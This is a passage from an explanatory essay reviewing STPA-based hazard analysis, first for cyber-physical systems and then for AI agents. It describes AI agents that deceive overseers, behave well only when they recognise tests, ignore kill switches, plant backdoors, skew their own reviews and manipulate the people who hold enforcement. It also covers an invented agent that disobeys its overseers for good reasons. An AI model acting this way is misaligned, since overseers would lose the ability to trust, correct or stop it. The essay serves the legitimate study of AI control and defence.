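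Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017), in *SAFE and Secure*, extended this to attacks by classifying errors by their immediate effect on a component, whatever caused them. They combined a standard classification of faults with an adversary model that security researchers have long used. Suppose the pump receives a message that the patient is breathing normally when the patient is not. The pump has the same wrong input whether a faulty sensor or an attacker is responsible, so the analyst can work out the consequences once for both.

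SAFE therefore includes an explicit adversary while keeping much of Young and Leveson's idea that analysts can leave causes until later. It can do both because its adversary is quite abstract, a source of bad effects on a component, and has no particular aim. Procter says SAFE is more effective than STPA for the hardware and software in a safety-critical system, but he does not offer it as a replacement. STPA would presumably still be needed for cases such as a nurse who sets the wrong dose on purpose.

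Yu and colleagues replace the control structure with a diagram of how data flows between functions such as encrypting, sending, receiving and checking data. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) had already combined STPA-Sec with threat models that use data flows. Yu and colleagues object that its diagram is the control structure with the arrows relabelled, so the diagram still lacks anything the control structure left out.

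For each function, Yu and colleagues ask what happens if the system doesn't carry it out, carries it out under bad conditions, or takes too long over it. In the car example, the phone has to encrypt its data with the server's public key before sending it. It might skip the encryption and report success, use a forged key or an altered algorithm, or take so long that the exchange fails. Their STPA-Sec analysis had a single entry, "Smartphone's software is modified maliciously", that covered three scenarios in the data-flow analysis. But a problem with encryption affects every service that uses it, such as registering, logging in and locking the door. The data-flow analysis is therefore better at showing a programmer where the weakness is, while STPA-Sec is better at showing which service would suffer.

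The attacker in the car example alters the phone's software or listens on the channel. Yu and colleagues include the car's user in the diagram but reduce everything the user does to one function, "human operation", because they focus on the equipment. Under their constraints, invalid users must not control the doors and valid users must always be able to. A valid user with bad intentions violates neither constraint, and the system must let him control the doors.

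*Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios* (de Souza, César and colleagues, 2020) makes a simpler addition that leaves the control structure unchanged. It gives the analyst STRIDE, a widely used checklist of attack types, for the fourth step. The name comes from the initials of the six types, which the tank can illustrate.

| Type of attack | On the water tank |
|---|---|
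| Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) | A laptop in the street sends readings in the gauge's name |
| Tampering (altering data or programs) | A stranger replaces the program that averages the readings |
| Repudiation (denying an action afterwards) | The caretaker raises the draining level and denies it |
| Information disclosure | A stranger learns from the controller's data when the tank is nearly full |
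| Denial of service | Junk traffic keeps the gauge readings from the controller |
| Elevation of privilege | A tenant who may only view the water level finds a way to change the setting |

de Souza and colleagues tried their extension on one example and report a more complete analysis at the concept stage. Carniel, Bezerra and Hirata (2025), in *Workflow for Conflict and Reinforcement Identification Based on STPA and STRIDE*, have since used it on a drone delivery system, to find where safety, cybersecurity and business requirements conflict or support one another.

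Most of the attacks in the table happen on a link or a component. Elevation of privilege describes a person who gains authority he shouldn't have, but the caretaker already has all he needs. Only repudiation fits him. The usual defence against it is a log of who changed the setting, which would help investigators after the flood and might deter a caretaker who worries about being caught.

### A smart meter, step by step

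The Southampton method describes the attacker in more detail than any of the others. Its worked example is a simplified version of Britain's smart meter system. The analysis begins, as in STPA, with the system's purpose, which is to keep accurate records of the electricity that a group of meters uses, track which meters are registered or retired, manage bills and disconnect customers who fall behind on payments. Each loss is a failure to do one of these things, such as holding inaccurate registration data. One hazard that could lead to that loss is that the system does not record registrations correctly.

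Next comes the control structure, in which one billing system controls many meters, and each meter controls the electricity supply to one home.

```
              BILLING SYSTEM
   bills,       |         ^  readings,
   disconnect   v         |  payments
                 METER
   disconnect   |         ^  electricity used,
                v         |  connection status
           ELECTRICITY SUPPLY
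```

The team then examines the control actions in the four usual ways. For example, the system acts unsafely if it registers an invalid meter, fails to register a meter when it should, or registers the same meter more than once. Duration doesn't apply, because registration happens at a single moment. The team turns these unsafe cases into requirements, such as that the system must never register a retired meter again.

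The team checks the requirements with Event-B, a mathematical language for describing how a system's state may change. In this case the state includes a set of registered meters and a set of retired ones, and the model has to preserve the rule

RegisteredMeters ∩ RetiredMeters = ∅

which says that no meter is in both sets. Suppose the model lets the billing system register any meter at all. Registering a retired one would then put it in both sets and break the rule. The team prevents this by allowing registration only when

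meter ∉ RetiredMeters

so that a newly registered meter cannot be in the retired set. Software called Rodin keeps track of what has to be proved and can search for counterexamples. If the proof fails, either the requirement or the design needs more work.

The analyst introduces the attacker at the sixth of nine steps, after identifying the control actions and before looking for causes. The analyst marks every link in the control structure that an adversary might feasibly reach as a "manipulation point", then fills in a profile of the adversary. In the published example, the adversary is a customer who cheats.

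| Part of the profile | The fraudulent customer |
|---|---|
| Intent | To lower the bill by tampering with the meter |
| Access | Two of the three links between the meter and the electricity supply |
| Information | Knows which link reports how much electricity the home uses |
| Actions | Intercepts that report and alters it, all the time |

The profile adds a hazard to the analysis, in which somebody falsifies the data between the supply and the meter to reduce the reported usage. It also adds two requirements. The meter must receive the average usage in its area and raise an alert if its readings are more than 25% below that average over a month. The billing system must flag any meter that sends an alert, or whose readings are more than 20% below the projection for that meter over a month. Both requirements add messages to the control structure, so the team would repeat the analysis with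 those messages included.

The new step finds a weakness that the earlier ones missed. The team had also modelled encryption between the meter and the billing system, but encryption doesn't prevent this attack because the customer changes the figure before the meter encrypts it. To find the weakness, an analyst has to consider a person with a reason to cheat and access to that wire.

The two requirements are less convincing as a defence. Suppose the billing system projects each month's usage from the month before, and the customer's true usage equals the local average. He could report 85% of his true usage in the first month and 76% in the second. The second figure is about 11% below the first and 24% below the average, so neither check is triggered, and he can go on paying for 76% of his electricity. The published profile would not reveal this, because its customer has one fixed action and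 knows nothing about the checks. The analyst could give the customer more information in the next round, which the method allows, and that could reveal the attack.

It is less clear whether this customer is inside or outside the system. The method defines an adversary as an "unauthorised party", but the customer is an ordinary user, and the control structure lists paying bills, which is really his job, among the meter's responsibilities. The team models only his tampering with a link, which he has no right to do. The team also compares an adversary to "a malicious environment", which puts the adversary, like the weather, under STPA's worst-case assumption. An electricity company employee who retires a friend's meter while it is still drawing power would not fit this description, since he uses an ordinary command and needs no manipulation point. The team does imagine a human operator in charge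 of the billing system, but that operator re-registers a retired meter by mistake because the readings look normal.

The team also applied the method to a group of drones, and changed the design after considering adversaries with different access and aims. Analysing one part of the system at a time caused trouble, because some of the components an adversary might use were outside the analysis. The team had to treat every input from elsewhere as compromised or leave inputs out altogether. It concludes that the method may be hard to apply to larger systems.

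### Whether starting from attackers narrows the search

The STPA-Sec side replies with Young and Leveson's objection to ranking threats, that an analyst who starts from attackers may miss those left off the list. Yu and colleagues agree, although they criticise STPA-Sec on other grounds. They add that methods that start with threats work less well for a new kind of system, where there is little experience to draw on. They compare starting with the system to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is.

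This reply is persuasive against methods that start with a catalogue of threats, but most of the repairs don't start with one. The Southampton team lists losses, hazards and unsafe control actions before it describes any attacker. de Souza and colleagues use their checklist only for the loss scenarios. Procter and colleagues classify errors by effect, and Yu and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of past attacks.

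Attack profiles are more exposed to it, because Altawairqi and Maarek recommend them partly to reduce the scope of the analysis. At the steel mill, profiles of four kinds of hacker would concentrate the work on networks and leave out the operator. But someone has to reduce the scope eventually. Yu and colleagues admit that methods based on STPA do not evaluate the scenarios they produce, although no company has the resources to deal with all of them. An attacker's skill and access are reasonable criteria for deciding which scenarios to deal with first.

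An analyst who writes no attacker profile probably has one in mind anyway. Leveson's adversary has access to the signals but no official position. The castle analogy also assumes an outsider, since stronger walls do nothing about an enemy who lives inside. A written profile at least lets a reviewer see who is missing from it. This is one reason the Southampton team gives for its template, which records that the analysts considered a given type of adversary and what they did about it.

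The narrowing comes from using profiles to discard scenarios. An analyst could instead complete the control structure first, then write a profile for each person in it as well as for the outsiders. In the tank example, the Southampton template is easy to fill in for the caretaker. He intends to flood the room, he has access to the draining level and the attic, he knows everything about the tank, and he can set the level at the rim and plug the overflow pipe. The template would only need a new definition of adversaries, because the current one limits them to unauthorised parties.

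## The case that an AI agent can be analysed as part of the system

The Southampton template could describe a caretaker who wants a flood, but other researchers have analysed an insider without using an attacker profile. Their insider is an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a task and carries them out with tools such as a code editor or an email account. They include the agent in the control structure with the people around it and run the four steps of ordinary STPA, with no separate security step.

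Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that STPA might work for AI agents because it has always had to deal with people, who resemble AI systems in some ways. The internal causes of behaviour are hard to see in both, and both may understand their situation and deceive others about it. They add that analysts have used STPA on organisations in which one chief executive directs thousands of employees, who together are far more capable than the executive. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because employees watch one another and most want to keep getting paid. The paper also acknowledges that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive.

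### A hostile goal as somebody else's mistake

Barrett and colleagues want a common way to describe how people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They sketch several arrangements, including one with an AI as the controller, and analyse the simplest. In that one, a human controller, such as the staff of a company that provides an AI service, oversees a process that contains an AI. The AI is at the bottom of the control diagram, where the water tank was, so the analyst's questions about beliefs concern the human.

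In the tank example, suppose a building manager supervises the caretaker who wants the flood. The analyst puts the manager at the top of the drawing and treats the caretaker and the tank together as the process that the manager controls. The manager can dismiss the caretaker, and failing to do so is an unsafe control action if the caretaker is about to flood the switchgear. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons the manager might fail to dismiss him, and one is that the manager believes the caretaker wants the room dry. The analysis then represents the caretaker's malice as a fault in the manager's process model, a kind of fault that ordinary STPA already covers.

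Barrett and colleagues do the same for an AI in six scenarios, two of which use terms from AI research. An AI is outer misaligned if its developers rewarded the wrong thing in training, and inner misaligned if training left it with a goal other than the one they rewarded.

| What is true of the AI | What the controller believes |
|---|---|
| Outer misaligned: training rewarded something close to the intended goal but not the same | It pursues the intended goal |
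| Inner misaligned: it picked up a different goal during training | It pursues the intended goal, as it seemed to in tests |
| It behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and has other aims | The tests verified its goals |
| It is more capable than the tests showed | The safeguards are strong enough for it |
| It is less capable than the job requires | It can do the job |
| Conditions have changed since training, and so has its behaviour | It still behaves as it did in tests |

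The last two rows have the same form as the row about deception, even though they involve no conflict of goals. This is close to Young and Leveson's idea that an analyst can describe a weakness without first identifying who or what would exploit it.

An engineer can't do much with the statement that an AI may have bad goals. Translating it into a controller's mistaken belief lets the engineer ask what feedback would have corrected that belief, and what the controller should do while still unsure. But the translation may also lead to the wrong remedy, because the obvious fix for a mistaken belief is better information. An analyst who has written "the manager misjudged the caretaker" may recommend more careful interviews, although an overflow pipe out of the caretaker's reach would protect the switchgear whatever the manager believed about him. Better information is also hard to get if the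 AI conceals its goals.

### The kill-switch row

Barrett and colleagues collect such scenarios in a table that analysts can use as prompts in the fourth step. They arrange it in two directions. People who run a system read it from hazard to cause, while people who make rules for AI may prefer to start from the cause. One row concerns a kill switch, which lets a person stop the AI altogether. That row is shown below from cause to hazard, with each column of the original on its own line.

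| Column | Entry | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of the life cycle | Operations | The AI is in use, and its design and training are over |
| Characteristics of the AI | Outer misalignment, agency, situational awareness | It has the wrong goal, acts by itself and understands its circumstances |
| Loss scenario | The AI's goals differ from those the designer intended and the controller assumes | It complies with commands only when they help its goals or do not get in their way |
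| Type of causal factor | Controller process model failure | The human has a false picture of the AI |
| Sub-type of loss scenario | Control action not provided, or provided for the wrong duration | The human does not stop the AI, or lets it run too long |
| Type of loss scenario | Unsafe control action | The fault is in what the human does |
| Control action | Continued AI operation / kill switch | The human can let the AI run or stop it |
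| Hazard | System safety constraint X not met | The analyst replaces X with a limit from the system at hand |

The row seems to combine two failures. In the first, the human never uses the switch, because a controller who wrongly thinks the AI shares the system's goals has no reason to stop it. In the second, the human uses the switch but the AI carries on, which is possible because the AI in the loss scenario complies only selectively. The paper's key has a separate type for this second failure, in which the process does not execute a control action or executes it badly. In their discussion of the controlled process, Barrett and colleagues treat an AI with goals of its own as a case of that type.

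The designer needs to know which failure to prevent. If the controller might not use the switch, they need better feedback, or a rule to stop the AI whenever there is serious doubt. If the AI might ignore the switch, the designer needs one that works without the AI's cooperation, for example by cutting the power to its computers. An analyst who relied on this row alone could improve the controller's feedback and still leave a switch that the AI can ignore.

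### Who may have bad intentions

Barrett and colleagues applied their table to an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags any sign of a planned bombing to a human intelligence officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human overseers sample the flagged and unflagged chats, compare them with other sources, and can adjust the agent or take it out of service. One unsafe control action would be for the overseers to return a faulty agent to service because they believe it is now safe.

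In one scenario, the developers trained the agent to value privacy highly, so it does not flag some threats because that would identify the people involved. In another, the overseers tell the agent to flag every chat that contains a certain word. The agent ignores the instruction because it works out that the false alarms would overwhelm the officers. The overseers then force the instruction through, which makes a missed threat more likely. This second agent serves the system's purpose better than its overseers do, but their process model is wrong about it too. The analysis therefore covers disobedience with good motives as well as bad ones.

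The paper reports that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many of the table's rows fitted. This is the authors' own assessment, based on a case they made up, and they don't claim that their framework is better than others.

Their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. The table includes many misaligned AIs, but it takes the misalignment as given and lists ways the controller could lose control as a result. They leave aside whether anyone should train more capable systems, and they regard it as an open question whether the framework would apply to an AI far more capable than people.

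Barrett and colleagues also leave out AI controllers, human controllers who work with an AI's help, collusion between AI agents, and people who subvert control from inside or outside the system. In the intelligence case, the officer who receives the flags is part of the controlled process along with the AI. The analysis covers an AI that hides a threat because it has its own view of the suspects, but not an officer who ignores a flag because he sympathises with them. The overseers would make the same mistake in both cases. The method would allow an analyst to add the officer, and the exclusion was probably meant to keep a first study small.

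Analysing an AI agent separately from the people in a system could hide risks that involve both. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a scheming AI to a human insider and checks a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, against the National Protective Security Authority's guidance on insider risk. The safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring and other controls to catch it. Checking the case against the guidance revealed possibilities that it had left aside. A person and an AI may work together, knowingly or not, or an outsider may manipulate them. RobotCorp covers misuse in a separate safety case, so an analyst who considers the two cases one at a time could miss a plot that involves both misuse and a misaligned AI.

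### An agent that takes orders and gives them

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse an AI that is a controller. Fillingham worked on both papers. The system they analyse is a company that develops advanced AI and has its own AI agent write code for it. They reconstruct a typical company from public documents, so their findings don't describe any particular company. They assume the company already monitors the agent, restricts what it can run, and normally has a person review its code before use.

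The analysis defines loss of control in this setting as being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes in time to prevent serious harm. The control structure has three controllers above the company's code.

| Controller | Control actions | One way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop the agent; replace its output with a more trusted model's | Stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
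| Software engineer | Stop the agent; instruct it by chat; change its permissions | Leaves the agent with more permissions than its task needs |
| AI coding agent | Write code; run commands on the company's computers | Writes code with a security weakness |

The agent is both a controller and a controlled process, like the tank's computer. The engineer also counts as a controlled process, but the analysis lists no control actions towards the engineer. It therefore shows how an engineer might mishandle the agent, but not how the company would restrain the engineer.

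Carlucci and colleagues list six losses. Four are damage to the company's ethical standards or safety policies, its reputation, its revenue and its legal standing. The analysis concentrates on the other two, loss of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Counting lost control as a loss is unusual in this method, because STAMP normally treats it as the way a loss comes about. The paper's definition of lost control also reads more like a hazard, since it refers to harm still to be prevented.

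The eight hazards are:

- The agent has more technical permissions than its task requires.
- The company uses the agent's output without effective independent checks.
- Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- Someone gives the agent a problem beyond the range for which the company has validated it.
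- The agent works faster than its overseers can detect trouble and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
- Something in the deployment prevents a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

None of these hazards mentions what the agent wants, so an analyst can use the list for a clumsy agent or a hostile one.

The paper's main example is a stop command that comes too late, after the agent has produced dangerous output. This can happen even if nothing breaks and nobody is wrong about the agent's goals. In one scenario, the overseers see that they need to act, but the company's approval procedure takes too long. In another, the warning arrives late or gets lost on the way. Automated systems may also have passed on the harmful code before the command arrives. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct,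 a person reviews an interaction around 30 minutes after it ends.

They derive the constraint that oversight must detect and intervene faster than the agent can do anything relevant to safety. If it can't, the system must slow the agent down or hold back its output. Like the overflow pipe, this delay protects the company whatever the agent's reasons, provided that the agent cannot remove it.

The paper connects the late stop command to the hazards about safeguards, permissions and unchecked output, but not to the hazard about speed, which seems the obvious match. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would draw different structures and find different hazards, and this omission is a small example of how much the results depend on judgement.

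### An honest explanation for a backdoor

An analyst would expect to find sabotage among the agent's own unsafe control actions, which include writing code that contains a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) and running commands that go beyond the task. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes cases of the second, in which models took unauthorised actions against real systems.

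In the fourth step, Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second copy of the model sort them into general patterns. The published list has 35 patterns and shows which unsafe control actions each could explain. Its only explanation for the backdoor is a controller that trusts the process below it too much and stops checking. Its two explanations for the excessive commands are a misunderstanding of the task's scope and information that belongs to some other situation. All three explanations are honest mistakes. A few other patterns describe an agent that resists its controllers, but the list does not connect them with either action.

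The third step therefore put the backdoor on the list without requiring anyone to think about motives, as Young and Leveson would predict. The fourth step, where an analyst using STPA-Sec would add deliberate causes, added none. This may be partly because the sorting reduced many specific scenarios to a few general ones. The authors describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

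In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) had earlier modelled an untrusted agent as a controller to analyse how a company's own research agent might leak its code. Mylius found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

### Gaps on paper and drift in practice

Carlucci and colleagues used two other methods alongside STPA. One was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for missing controllers, missing feedback and unassigned responsibilities in a document that describes how a system is meant to operate. AI developers publish no such document, so the team wrote one from companies' safety policies, risk reports and current laws, and recorded where these sources lacked information.

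They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public record describes four important tasks without naming anyone to do them:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk, including the quarterly summaries that California law requires;
- pausing or restricting the model;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The record also lists an officer who may allow a model into temporary use before a full audit, but nobody with the power to withdraw it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such people without saying so publicly. If a company has nobody in that role, that would help explain a late stop command, because the company is likely to lose time deciding who may restrict the model.

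The same document describes security that should withstand unsophisticated insiders and non-state attackers. Its threat model excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers. An analyst who treats a coding agent as an insider would have to decide whether it is a sophisticated one.

FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm even when every control works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns. In the first, the same company policies govern the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster loosens all of them together. In the second, the company upgrades its model overnight but leaves the monitoring tuned to the old one. In the other two, the agent influences the checks on its own work. Its code gradually fills the tests and examples that reviewers use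 to judge its later code. It also explains each change, and a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to confirm it rather than judge the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could do this.

All four patterns can arise with an agent that is doing its best. Carlucci and colleagues state that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems acting in good faith under imperfect conditions, and that an agent strategically adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. They had rejected an older method, the hazard and operability study, partly because it assumes a clear design intent rather than an adversary. FRAM has a similar weakness by that standard, although they chose it to study gradual decline rather than attack. They also worked only from documents, whereas FRAM calls for observing people at work.

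Their statement applies to FRAM but not to STPA, which doesn't assume good faith. However, STPA doesn't prompt the analyst to imagine bad faith, and the backdoor shows what can happen without such a prompt.

### Which of these is STPA-Sec in substance

None of these analyses adds a security step, but an analysis could do what STPA-Sec does without using its name. A simple test from *SAMD* (2026), a paper about a tool for finding false-data attacks on medical devices, is whether the analyst considers scenarios in which an attacker's actions are the cause.

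Barrett and colleagues pass the test for one kind of attacker. Their fourth step covers an AI that pursues its own goals and deceives its controllers, but not outside attackers or human insiders. The STPA part of the paper by Carlucci and colleagues is further from STPA-Sec, even though it gives the agent more authority. It lists stolen intellectual property as a loss and a backdoor as an unsafe control action, but it considers only honest errors as causes of the backdoor.

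Ordinary STPA can nevertheless reveal an attack. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses, then applies STPA to the tool itself, treating the model and the on-call engineer as controllers. Checking the four types of unsafe control action revealed ordinary lapses, such as a call to the model that leaves no record, but also a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis. The attacker corrupts the information the model receives, as in Leveson's brake example, while the model goes on doing its job.

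Two other 2026 papers concern AI rather than adversaries. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers that learn by trial and error instead of following written rules. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI, partly because developers often specify an AI's behaviour through examples rather than procedures. The question applies to any analysis that models an AI agent as a controller. The analyst of the water tank could read the computer's decision rule and find the averaging that made it open the drain too late, but nobody can read an agent's decision rule in the same way.

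An agent's position in the control diagram may also matter less than a valve's. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, places the agent under a monitoring system, the monitoring system under the company's leaders, and the leaders under society. The essay argues that a capable agent can "act back on any level" of this hierarchy, for example by influencing the people who make the rules. That potentially makes this a security problem. If so, an analyst would have to consider paths from the agent to every controller above it, not only the one it reports to.

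*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, by Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), is the closest work to STPA-Sec in substance. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Nobody attacked the agent, but Doshi and colleagues point out that the same harms can come from a model's mistake or from a deliberate attack, and they look for defences that work in both cases.

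The analysis starts with what each affected person values and defines a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The losses lead to two requirements. Emails about a change must contain no private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell all invitees about a change. These requirements become exact rules about which data may go into which tool and which action must follow which. Depending on the rule, a separate program would block an action, require it, allow it or ask the user first.

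This program would check every action before it happens, so the agent could not get round a rule by ignoring it. It would rely on labels marking, for example, whether an event's title is private, and a wrong label could let a leak through. Doshi and colleagues tested a logical model of the design with software that tries every sequence of events up to a certain length. The software soon found a leak in the model without the rules but none after they were added. The agent could still move a meeting and notify people under the rules. The researchers have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

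This work is the closest to STPA-Sec in its aim but follows the least of its procedure. Doshi and colleagues draw no control structure and do not go through the four types of unsafe control action. Their defences still carry over well to an agent with bad intentions. An agent that moved a job interview to an unworkable time and promptly told everyone would break neither rule. But they list moving an important meeting by mistake among the risks, and a rule that the user must confirm such moves would also stop sabotage. The analyst could write that rule without considering the agent's motives.

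This agent is easier to analyse because it has only three tools. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. The coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues describe can write code and run commands on a company's computers. To protect the company in the same way, someone would have to specify in advance which commands are harmful.

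## The case that an agent with its own goals defeats the analysis

Like the analysis of the water tank, an STPA analysis of a coding agent begins with a drawing of who controls what. Some writers on AI risk think a capable enough agent would make any such drawing false. They discuss human control of AI in general, not STPA, but their argument applies to every method that starts from a control structure.

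Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, made the case in *Control Inversion*, released in November 2025. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His summary of it, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create*, lists five properties that meaningful human control requires. They might look like this for a building manager who supervises the tank's caretaker.

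| Property | What the manager would have |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | An understanding of what the caretaker is doing and why |
| Goal modification | The power to give him a different job |
| Behavioural boundaries | A way to keep him out of the attic |
| Decision override | The power to reset a draining level he has chosen |
| Emergency shutdown | The power to remove him at once |

The first row describes the manager's process model, and the other four are control actions or depend on them. Aguirre argues that people could not have this much control over a superintelligence, for three reasons. Control would set them against an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Even an AI whose goals matched theirs perfectly would think too fast and too deeply for their control to mean much. And companies racing one another, under economic pressure to delegate, tend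 to undermine their own controls. Only the first reason depends on the AI having goals that conflict with people's.

Barrett and colleagues summarise control inversion as the AI coming to control its human controllers, and add that an AI may have a process model of the person overseeing it. In STPA's terms, the agent's feedback to the overseer then also serves as a control action, and the overseer's control actions also serve as feedback to the agent.

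| What passes between them | With the overseer as controller | With the agent as controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the agent | Feedback on the agent's work | Control actions that shape what the overseer decides |
| Commands from the overseer | Control actions | Feedback on what the overseer believes and will allow |

An analyst could draw this second loop, since STPA lets any component in the diagram control another. But the agent has no authority over its overseer, so an analyst working from job descriptions would leave the loop out.

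### Removing assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky approaches the problem through computer security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it Coral, a security professional, tells Amber, a philanthropist, that an attacker's hostility matters less than its optimisation, meaning that something is steering the system towards states its designers did not foresee. An AI with no ill will could do that. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* makes the related point that an AI should not be an adversary at all if everything goes right, but that its makers still have to look for clever, unexpected ways it could pursue its goals.

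Coral calls the usual response to attackers "ordinary paranoia". A programmer imagines a thief reading the password file, so he encrypts the file and hides the key, and then perhaps hides a key to the key. Someone with the deeper skill tries to stop relying on the assumption that nobody will read the file. If the computer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is enough to check the password but not to recover it, a thief who reads the file still can't log in with its contents.

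This is surprisingly close to the view of Young and Leveson, who also prefer one general defence to a list of blocked threats. The overflow pipe removes the need to assume that the drain will open in time, much as the hash removes the need to assume that the file stays secret.

Yudkowsky goes further, saying that builders of advanced AI should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, and should not rely on clever defences to make it fail. On that view, building an agent that would flood the room if it could is already a mistake, however good its restraints, and analysing the restraints comes too late. This is good advice about what to build, but it doesn't help an operator who has already installed an agent and cannot tell whether it is that kind.

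### Feedback that the agent writes

The operator would like to learn the agent's goals by watching it. Unlike a water gauge, whose reading doesn't depend on what anyone wants it to show, an agent produces much of what its overseers see, including its test answers and its explanations of its own work. If the agent wants them to believe something false, further reports may not correct that belief.

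Suppose the overseers think there is one chance in ten that an agent has a hidden aim. They devise a test that an agent with no hidden aim always passes and an agent with one fails half the time. After ten passes in a row, the chance of a hidden aim is down to about one in 9,000. But if an agent with a hidden aim recognises the test and behaves well during it, both kinds of agent pass every time. Passing is then not evidence either way, and the chance is still one in ten after a thousand tests. Overseers who don't know this will believe the chance is one in 9,000 after ten passes, so the tests will have made their process model less accurate.

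The argument is strongest when the deception is nearly perfect. If a deceptive agent recognises only nine tests in ten, and fails the others half the time, ten passes lower the chance that the agent is deceptive from 10% to about 6%, but a hundred lower it to about one in 1,500. This calculation assumes that the overseers know how often the agent recognises a test, and that it recognises each one independently of the others.

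Some of this is already happening. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability, which makes it harder for overseers to follow what a model is doing.

Obedience can mislead in the same way. One row in the table by Barrett and colleagues describes an AI that does what it is commanded to do, but because of its own decisions rather than the commands. If a manager tells the caretaker to lower the draining level in a dry month and he does it, the manager learns little, because the caretaker has nothing to lose until it rains.

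The natural reply is to collect feedback that the agent cannot write. The manager could put a float switch just below the rim, in a locked housing, with its own wire to the office. A company could have the computer log every command its coding agent runs and store the log where the agent has no access. Then an agent with a hidden aim has to behave well, not just report that it did. If it behaves well whenever someone is watching, and someone always is, the company may never learn its aim but won't be harmed by it.

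That reply is convincing for water, because a float switch measures the hazard itself, but less convincing for a backdoor. The reviewers have a complete and accurate record of the code, since the code is what the agent delivered, but they may not recognise the backdoor in it. Their feedback then fails because they can't interpret it, which is more likely with a more capable agent. Monitoring also has to cover everything the agent can do, because an agent that knows what isn't recorded can wait to act until it is unrecorded.

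### An agent that changes the structure

The last two steps of STPA rely on the control structure that the analyst drew in the second step. Suppose the caretaker is also the building's electrician. He can rewire the gauge, reprogram the controller and disconnect the float switch, so by the time of the flood the drawing may no longer match the building. A coding agent ordinarily changes software, and its monitor, the rules that limit it and the command that stops it are usually software too.

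Barrett and colleagues give an example in which every arrow stays in place. A system that accepts a stop command should first check that the command comes from a genuine controller, so that a stranger can't stop it. An AI that manipulated this check could classify its real overseer as an impostor and refuse the command, apparently for good security reasons. The safeguard against outsiders would then protect the AI from its overseer, much as the strengthened cockpit door on the Germanwings flight kept the captain out.

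*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, lists the premises of a more general argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Nobody has ever built complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. Mathematical proof can approach certainty about a program but never reach it, especially if the program modifies itself. A self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, so no guarantee about its properties will last. Yampolskiy concludes that permanently safe superintelligence is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

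This is a persuasive argument against permanent guarantees, but STPA doesn't offer one. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can promise to find every hazard. The premise about storage also assumes that the agent can write to some outside location and later run what it wrote. An analyst can check whether a particular installation allows this.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) responds similarly to the claim that a superintelligence would quickly get past any control. To do that, the AI would have to find a flaw, obtain the information and means to exploit it, and act before anyone took countermeasures. Each of these depends on the architecture as well as on the AI's intelligence. Designers can therefore put enforcement out of the agent's reach, for example in a mechanical limiter or a checking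 program on a separate computer that the agent has no permission to change.

This reply has two weak points. One is that withholding information from the agent may not work. The same paper reports an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence. Hiding the plumbing plans from the caretaker does not help if he can infer where the pipes run.

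The other weak point is people, since the paper concedes that manipulating them can get around physical constraints. Someone holds the key to the locked housing, and someone can change the permissions on the separate computer. A caretaker who cannot reach the overflow pipe may be able to persuade a plumber to cap it. An analyst could include this by drawing an arrow from the agent to each person who can change the enforcement and asking what the agent could tell them. In a company where the agent talks to everyone, this would require many arrows.

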